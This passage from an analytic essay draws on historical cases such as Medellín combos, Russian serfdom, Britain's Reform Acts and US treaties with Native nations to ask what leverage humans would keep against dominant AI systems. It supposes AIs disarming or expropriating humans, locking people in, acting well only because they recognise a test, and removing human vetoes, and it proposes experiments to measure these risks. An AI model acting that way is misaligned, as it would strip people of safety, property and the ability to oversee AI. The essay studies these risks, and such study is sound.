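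Many combos charge a weekly security fee, usually a small one. Among those who paid, the median was about $1 for a household and $2 for a business, or 3% of its profits. About half of respondents expected threats or violence if they refused. Combos took much more from outsiders, such as bus lines and delivery drivers, and seldom gave them anything in return.

Combo leaders said they governed largely to protect their drug profits, because quiet streets gave the police less reason to come. To test this, Blattman and colleagues used a 1987 change in district borders that left some blocks closer to police stations and city offices than similar blocks across the border. Where the change brought the state 400 metres closer, residents reported 23% more combo rule three decades later. The increase seems to have come mainly from neighbourhoods with profitable drug markets.

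Combos therefore treated residents fairly well partly because disorder would attract a stronger power that could hurt the combos, a motive that Olson's theory leaves out. A few humans with little to tax might benefit from the same motive if AIs feared that mistreating them would make another AI or a human government intervene. A single enforcer with no rival or stronger power to fear would not have this motive.

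Some combos openly favoured whoever paid them or had the best connections, and residents had few ways to hold them to account. Still, only 46% agreed that their neighbourhood would be better off without its combo, and some feared what would replace it.

### Closed borders in El Salvador

Gangs in El Salvador gave people much less in return. Until the government began mass arrests in 2022, MS-13 and the rival 18th Street gang controlled many neighbourhoods. Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi compared residents of gang territory with people living just outside it. Those inside had lower incomes, less education and fewer possessions, and these gaps had not existed before the gangs arrived.

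Gangs restricted movement to keep control of their territory, and this was an important reason for the gap. Residents who could not safely cross a boundary had fewer jobs to choose from. Exposure to violence did not explain the gap, so counting murders would have missed much of the harm.

Blattman and colleagues suggest that Salvadoran gangs could be repressive because the country had almost no retail drug trade for disorder to disrupt. But the gangs also earned money from extortion, so by Olson's reasoning they should have wanted residents to be richer. They may have valued control of their territory more than the extra income from letting people travel to better jobs.

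### Peace, taxes and freedom to leave

These cases involve three outcomes that Olson's theory makes it easy to confuse: how much violence people face, how much the ruler takes from them, and how easily they can leave. A ruler can reduce violence while taking more from people, or take little while making it harder for them to leave.

| Case | Violence | Extraction | Freedom to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
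| Armed groups settle at Congolese mines and villages | Fighting for coltan mines rose first. | Groups imposed regular taxes, though households still gained under some of them. | Miners in many gold areas needed a permit to work. The study did not measure limits on leaving. |
| Soldiers drive the FDLR from its villages | Pillaging rose by 350%. | Theft replaced regular taxes. | Not measured |
| The PCC enters a favela | Violent crime fell by 8% to 11%. | Dealers had to buy a fixed amount of drugs. | Dealers could not escape its power in prison. |
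| The Mexican Mafia taxes gangs in Los Angeles | It settled disputes but used force against those who didn't pay. | Dealers paid a tax on sales. | Dealers who expected to go to jail could not escape it. |
| Combos govern in Medellín | They stopped some fights and thefts, but the study did not measure the effect on total violence. | Residents paid small fees and outside drivers paid large ones. | Not measured |
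| Gangs hold territory in El Salvador | They provided little or no order. | Residents paid extortion and had lower incomes. | Gangs severely restricted movement. |

The best evidence that one dominant power can reduce violence comes from São Paulo, where the effect was modest. None of the studies shows that a single ruler takes less than rivals would. The Congolese households that gained had been living with plunder, so their gains fit Grossman's view that even a selfish ruler can be better than effective predators.

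The Salvadoran gangs closed borders against their rivals, which a single AI enforcer would not need to do. But if it ruled everywhere, people would lose the chance to emigrate that Bostrom saw in a divided world. They might also lose it under rival AIs with separate territories, because each AI could lock its people in to stop them from working for a competitor.

Olson thinks rivalry can turn out better for subjects when no group can defeat the others and the groups live mixed together. None can then rule a separate territory, so they have reason to share power and set up independent courts, as he thinks happened in England after the civil wars of the 17th century. If each group has its own territory, the likely result is several small autocracies. AIs that ran on the same networks and in the same data centres would be mixed together. But England's settlement protected groups that already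 had power, and most people did not get the vote for another two centuries. Humans without any power of their own could wait even longer for a say in government.

### Testing whether an AI enforcer has Olson's motive

Researchers could give an AI agent the power to tax weaker agents whose work it needed, then change one condition at a time. In one version, output would follow the formula at the start of this section. In another, the weaker agents would still produce 50 even if the enforcer took everything. An enforcer that cared only about long-run revenue should take 50% in the first version and 100% in the second.

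Researchers could also tell the enforcer that a different agent would replace it after the next round, or give it another source for everything the weaker agents produced. If it then seized the weaker agents' property, its earlier restraint probably came from Olson's motive. If it still took only 20% under every condition, something else was restraining it, such as values it had learned in training. That would be better news for humans, unless the enforcer was behaving well because it recognised the test.

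An enforcer might also fail to act in its own interest. In the experiment by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, AI leaders often exploited followers who could later leave, although replacements reduced the leaders' losses. If an enforcer kept taking 80% when taking 50% would bring it more, humans could not rely even on its self-interest to limit what it took.

Outside the laboratory, the enforcer's accounts would be more informative than its promises, because they would show how much of its income came from human work and whether that income fell when it raised taxes. If it had Olson's motive, it should pay for schools, medicine and repairs when these would bring in more tax than they cost, and stop when they no longer would. Automation would probably reduce the value of human work in some places before others, so protection could be compared between them. If protection got worse first where human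 work had lost the most value, people elsewhere would be warned of how the enforcer would treat them later.

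## What gave weaker parties leverage, and whether humans would have it

Some weaker groups have won better terms than a ruler would have given them just to protect future taxes. In some cases employers needed their labour or rulers feared a revolt. Other groups could choose between powerful rivals or were still strong enough to bargain. Each of these sources of leverage has failed somewhere, and it is unclear which humans would keep if AIs did most of the work and fighting.

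### Scarce workers in England and Russia

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and killed at least a third of the population. Landlords had as much land as before but far fewer people to work it, so the survivors could demand higher wages. In 1349 the king ordered anyone under 60 who was fit and had no land, trade or craft to live on to work for whoever required it, at the wages customary a few years before the plague (Fordham University's *Ordinance of Laborers, 1349*). Under Fordham University's *Statute of Laborers, 1351*, people who refused these terms faced prison. The editor calls this law a "vain attempt". Wages rose, and serfdom had almost disappeared from England by about 1500.

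In Russia, a shortage of workers led to serfdom instead. In *The Causes of Slavery*, Evsey Domar (1969) explained why landlords might want serfdom. Suppose a peasant family produces 100 a year and needs 30 to live. If land is plentiful and families can move, lords who compete for workers have to leave each family nearly all of the 100. If the law ties the family to one lord, he can take up to 70. Domar concluded that a country cannot have free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work all at the same time.

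Freeing the peasants might raise output without benefiting their lords. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and is paid 90, while a serf produces 70 and costs 30 to keep. The lord makes 10 from the free worker and 40 from the serf, so he keeps the serf even though output is 30 lower.

From the late 15th century, Moscow fought long wars and gave land to soldiers, who were supposed to live off the peasants on it. Many peasants left for newly conquered land along the Volga. Great landowners lured others away from the soldiers' estates with privileges and protection. The soldiers wanted the state to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did. According to Russian Life (2019), lords at first had five years to recover a runaway, and the limit later rose to 10, 15 and then 25 years. The law code of 1649 abolished the time limit. Milestone Documents' *Great Muscovite Law Code* describes how officials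 were to use old land registers to return runaways to their original estates, along with their wives, children and movable property.

Domar admitted that his theory did not explain why serfdom failed to return to England. Naked Capitalism's *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion* (2018) summarises the opposing view that the plague helped end serfdom by leaving empty farms and workshop jobs for peasants to move to. The historian Robert Brenner denied that the balance of land and labour affected serfdom at all. Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's idea in Bohemia and found that economic fundamentals helped shape serfdom, although politics could matter too.

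Domar suspected that English landlords were too divided to restore serfdom. Those who had lost the most peasants gained from letting workers move, while those who had lost few wanted to stop them. The commentary in UMSL's *The Statute of Labourers, 1351* says that wage limits helped smaller landlords at the expense of workers and great magnates, who could afford to pay more. In Russia, peasants lost their most powerful allies when Ivan the Terrible and a later civil war weakened the magnates who favoured free movement.

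The Russian state acted as a shared enforcer for landlords by stopping them from taking one another's peasants. This kept the peace among lords and took away the peasants' main source of leverage. AIs could do the same to humans. If three AIs needed people to run their chip factories, they would have to compete on wages and working conditions. An enforcer that banned them from hiring one another's workers would make the AIs better off and the workers worse off.

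### The threat of revolt

Rulers sometimes share power because they fear losing all of it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich in 19th-century Europe gave the vote to people who would then tax them, because no other promise to share their wealth would have been believable.

Suppose a successful revolt would be worth 400 to the poor, and the rich can hand over at most 50 a year. The poor value each year's payment at nine-tenths of the one before, so permanent payments would be worth 500, enough to prevent a revolt. But the rich will pay only in years when a revolt is possible. If a revolt is possible one year in ten, the expected payments are worth only 95 in total, so the poor revolt while they can. If it is possible nine years in ten, the expected payments are worth 455 and the poor accept them. Giving the poor the vote prevents a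 revolt in both cases, because they can then set taxes themselves even in years when they couldn't revolt.

A group that can rarely threaten its rulers may therefore win the vote, while one that can often threaten them gets only payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced welfare programmes before full democracy. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal proposition behind this result. The model also assumes that rulers cannot take the vote back, but sometimes they do. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, but new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851.

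Britain's Reform Act of 1832 provides a test. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm labourers rose up in the Swing riots. The election of April to June 1831 was effectively a referendum on reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They found that nearby riots led voters and local patrons to support reformers. Their most cautious estimate attributes about half of the reformers' gains since 1830 to the riots.

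Aidt and Franck checked whether the riots had broken out in places that were already turning towards reform. The riots spread along roads from Sevenoaks in Kent, so the two estimated the effect of riots from each constituency's travel time to Sevenoaks. The estimated effect was large enough to explain the reformers' entire gain. The number of riots near a constituency also did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which came before most of the riots.

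This is good evidence that unrest changed votes, but it does not show that fear of revolution decided every stage of reform. In *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?* (2019), Aidt and Franck studied the House of Commons vote of March 1831, when the bill passed by 302 to 301. They found that peaceful campaigning, mass support and some politicians' own interests mattered. Urban violence had some influence, but rural violence had none.

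Historians also disagree about what the prime minister, Earl Grey, intended. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him as saying "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The economist Martin Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey's statements and make errors in presenting the evidence. The wider theory also draws on other cases. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats led to reform elsewhere in 19th-century Europe and in Africa.

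The farm labourers who rioted did not get the vote. The act roughly doubled the electorate, from 2–3% of England's population to 4–6%, but most of the new voters owned or rented valuable property. The acts of 1867 and 1884 extended the vote to many more people. Governments then expanded schooling, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900.

### Rivals who court outsiders

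Weaker groups can also gain when stronger groups compete for their support. In 1866 a Liberal government tried to give more British men the vote. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives joined some Liberals to defeat the bill, and the government fell. Disraeli then passed a broader reform in 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Some historians think Disraeli hoped that new voters would reward the Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this, because the reform added far more voters in towns, where the party was weak, and the Conservatives lost the next election. They argue that riots and economic hardship had convinced both parties that reform was inevitable, so each tried to control its terms. On either view, rivalry between the parties helped outsiders, since Disraeli needed Liberal votes and had to offer more than the bill he had defeated.

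Outsiders can benefit from rivalry only if they have something both sides want and are free to give it to either. Suppose two AIs each need 10 more units of electricity to win a contest worth 100, and one human-owned company has the only 10 for sale. The AIs could bid the price up to nearly 100. If ten such companies each had 10 to sell, they would undercut one another until the price barely covered their costs. Humans might therefore have to act together to gain much from rivalry between AIs.

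An AI might also break its promises after winning, as the Spanish did with their allies in Mexico. Outsiders are safer if the rivalry continues and the winner expects to need them again.

### Treaties that became harsher

Native American nations once had several of these sources of leverage. The early United States had a small army and feared that Native nations might ally with Britain or Spain. It generally preferred to buy land by treaty rather than fight for it.

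In *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians* (2012), the political scientist Arthur Spirling used the texts of nearly 600 agreements to measure how this changed. Spirling compared their language by computer and placed each one on a scale of how harsh its requirements were for the tribes that signed. Well-understood examples helped show what the scale measured.

Spirling found that US treaties with American Indian tribes became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes grew weaker. They changed little in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes, though historians had often treated that year as a turning point. In a summary, *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (2014), Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to a weaker party facing overwhelming power.

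The timing supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because other things changed too. Britain stopped backing Native resistance after the War of 1812, so tribes lost a powerful ally as well as relative strength. We also can't tell from a treaty's text whether the government kept its word. In 1851 and 1852, Native nations in California signed 18 treaties that set aside land for them, but the Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties, so the signers lost more than the texts suggest.

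### Would humans still be useful?

Workers in England gained leverage because landlords could not replace them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could remain worth trading with for longer than many people expect. At first, humans might still do some valuable tasks better than AIs. Later, they could rely on *comparative advantage*, which is why a highly paid lawyer gains by hiring an accountant.

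How much people could earn this way depends on how expensive AI labour is. Suppose a person takes two hours to repair a server and a robot takes six minutes. If an hour of the robot's time is worth $500 elsewhere, the repair takes $50 of its time, so an AI could pay a person up to $25 an hour for the job. Now suppose the AI can build as many robots as it likes, and each costs $5 an hour to own and run. Once it has enough of them, a robot can do the repair for 50 cents, so the same person could earn at most 25 cents an hour for the same work.

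The dispute is therefore largely about which resources AIs would run short of. A lasting shortage of chips or robots would help human workers by keeping AI labour expensive, but a shortage of land or energy would hurt them because people need both to live. Even a lasting shortage of chips or robots would give humans little leverage if AIs could force them to work without pay.

Domar's theory suggests that AIs would have no reason to enslave humans if labour became cheap enough. When workers are so plentiful that wages fall to the bare cost of living, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably more productive. Owning people is then pointless, and they become free "provided they stay poor". Copying AIs could make labour plentiful in the same way, but AIs would then also have little reason to compete for humans.

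AI agents might still want the land that humans live on. Domar notes that a switch from crops to sheep in medieval England could have created a surplus of workers, because sheep need a lot of land and few people. Landlords needed tenants to grow crops, but gained by removing them if they wanted the land for pasture. Data centres and solar farms also need a lot of land and few workers.

People might keep paying for human teachers, musicians or priests even if AIs could do these jobs better. This would let humans earn money from one another, but it wouldn't give AIs a reason to protect humans unless AIs wanted those services too.

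In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib says the basic model applies only to AIs that are neither too weak to threaten humans nor so strong that they have little to lose from a war. Human labour could therefore help keep the peace during a transition, while AIs still needed people and could not easily defeat them. It is unlikely to protect humans permanently if AIs can keep making better and cheaper workers.

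### Would humans still be dangerous or worth courting?

Rulers have usually needed soldiers, who may refuse to fire on their own people. In Germany in 1918 and 1919, army units were in revolt when the old elite accepted democracy. An AI enforcer with robotic police would not have this weakness unless some of the AIs controlling the robots sided with humans.

Humans might be able to do serious damage even if they could not win. Suppose they could destroy 5% of an enforcer's computing power before it defeated them. The enforcer should be willing to give up almost 5% to avoid that loss. But if it could disarm humans and lose only 1%, it would do better to disarm them. A threat large enough to be worth removing but too small to deter an attack could make humans less safe.

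If humans could pose a threat for only a few years, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that they should use it to demand lasting power instead of payments, because a generous income would be easier to take away later. They might insist that an enforcer's most important actions require human approval, or that people keep control of some of its weapons. AIs might also make concessions only to the people they needed most. Just as property owners got the vote after farm labourers rioted, power station operators might get a secure place in the new order while everyone else was left out.

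Rivalry among AIs could give humans leverage for longer than the threat of revolt could, because humans would not have to defeat anyone. A little human power could decide a contest between closely matched AIs. But this leverage would disappear if the AIs made peace, or if an enforcer banned them from making separate deals with humans. Humans would then need the enforcer to protect them.

The balance of power could also change much faster than it did between the United States and Native nations. About 40 years passed between the earliest treaties in Spirling's study and the harsher ones. If humans started with half of all power and their share halved every year, they would have less than 2% after five years. An agreement that reflected each side's strength at signing would soon give humans far more than they could defend.

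### Other holds on AIs

People own the chip factories, power stations and data centres that AIs depend on. This is probably people's strongest source of leverage today, because AIs need constant electricity and replacement chips every few years. But people would have to agree to use it. Companies and governments that profited most from AIs might refuse to switch them off, much as landlords short of workers had reason to ignore wage limits. People would lose this leverage once AIs could run, repair and defend the whole supply chain themselves.

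Legal title could last longer if AIs relied on the same property records as humans, as Hanson and Assadi expect. Even then, AIs could take human property legally. If they controlled a legislature, for example, they could pass a 5% annual tax on wealth. Humans without wages who earned 3% a year on their savings would lose about 2% a year, and half of their savings would be gone in roughly 34 years, even if they spent nothing. AIs with large incomes from work could pay the same tax and still grow richer. Humans could therefore end up with nothing under a law that treated everyone equally, although they might live well for decades first.

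AIs that cared about humans could protect them even after humans had lost all their power. Acemoglu and Robinson think changing values mostly explain why British women won the vote, since the suffragettes' protests did not seriously threaten revolution. They add that this reform did little to redistribute wealth from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist it. AIs that controlled resources far beyond Earth might likewise give up little by keeping humans safe and comfortable. If this took a thousandth of what they owned, even slight concern for humans might be enough, unless the AIs had a stronger desire that conflicted with it. But training might fail to produce this concern, or AIs that had it might lose power to AIs that didn't.

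Rules made while humans are still strong are likely to last only if they affect who holds power later. Treaties with Native nations left enforcement to the United States, which could ignore the treaties as it grew stronger. Britain's reforms let new voters help elect the governments that would make later laws. A written promise by AIs to respect human property would be like the treaties. An enforcer that could not change its own rules or make new weapons without human consent would be closer to Britain's reforms, as long as AIs could not coerce that consent or build a replacement enforcer.

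Human labour, the threat of revolt and control of hardware all give humans less leverage as AIs become more capable. AIs' concern for humans and well-designed early rules could keep their value, but humans would have to secure both while they still had leverage from the other sources. How long that would be is uncertain, although several signs of it are already measurable.

| Source of leverage | What would end it | What researchers could measure now |
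|---|---|---|
| Human labour | AIs can add workers for less than people need to live on. | Compare the cost of AI and human labour for the same jobs in chip factories, power stations and data centres. |
| Threat of revolt | AIs can police people without human help. | Count the military and police systems that can use force without a person's approval. |
| Rivalry among AIs | AIs agree not to compete for human support. | Test whether agents offer people worse terms after they can talk privately with their rivals. |
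| Control of hardware and energy | AIs can run and replace the machines they need. | Record how long a data centre can operate without staff, and how quickly people can shut it down without help from an AI. |
| Legal title | AIs can ignore courts or rewrite the law. | Track how often people recover property that an AI agent has wrongly transferred. |
| AIs' concern for humans | AIs with other values replace those that care. | Test whether an agent protects weaker parties when it gains nothing, and whether models it helps train do the same. |
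| Early rules | AIs can change or bypass the rules. | Let test agents try to remove a human veto over a simulated enforcer. |

Researchers could also adapt Spirling's method to contracts between people and AI agents. They could collect agreements for similar goods each year and score them on price, the right to cancel and who pays when something goes wrong. If the terms became harsher for people as agents became more capable, people might be losing bargaining power even though every contract was still voluntary. Researchers would have to separate this from ordinary market changes, perhaps by comparing customers who could easily switch suppliers with those who could not. They should also check whether agents kept their promises, because the Native nations in California lost land that their treaties had set aside for them.
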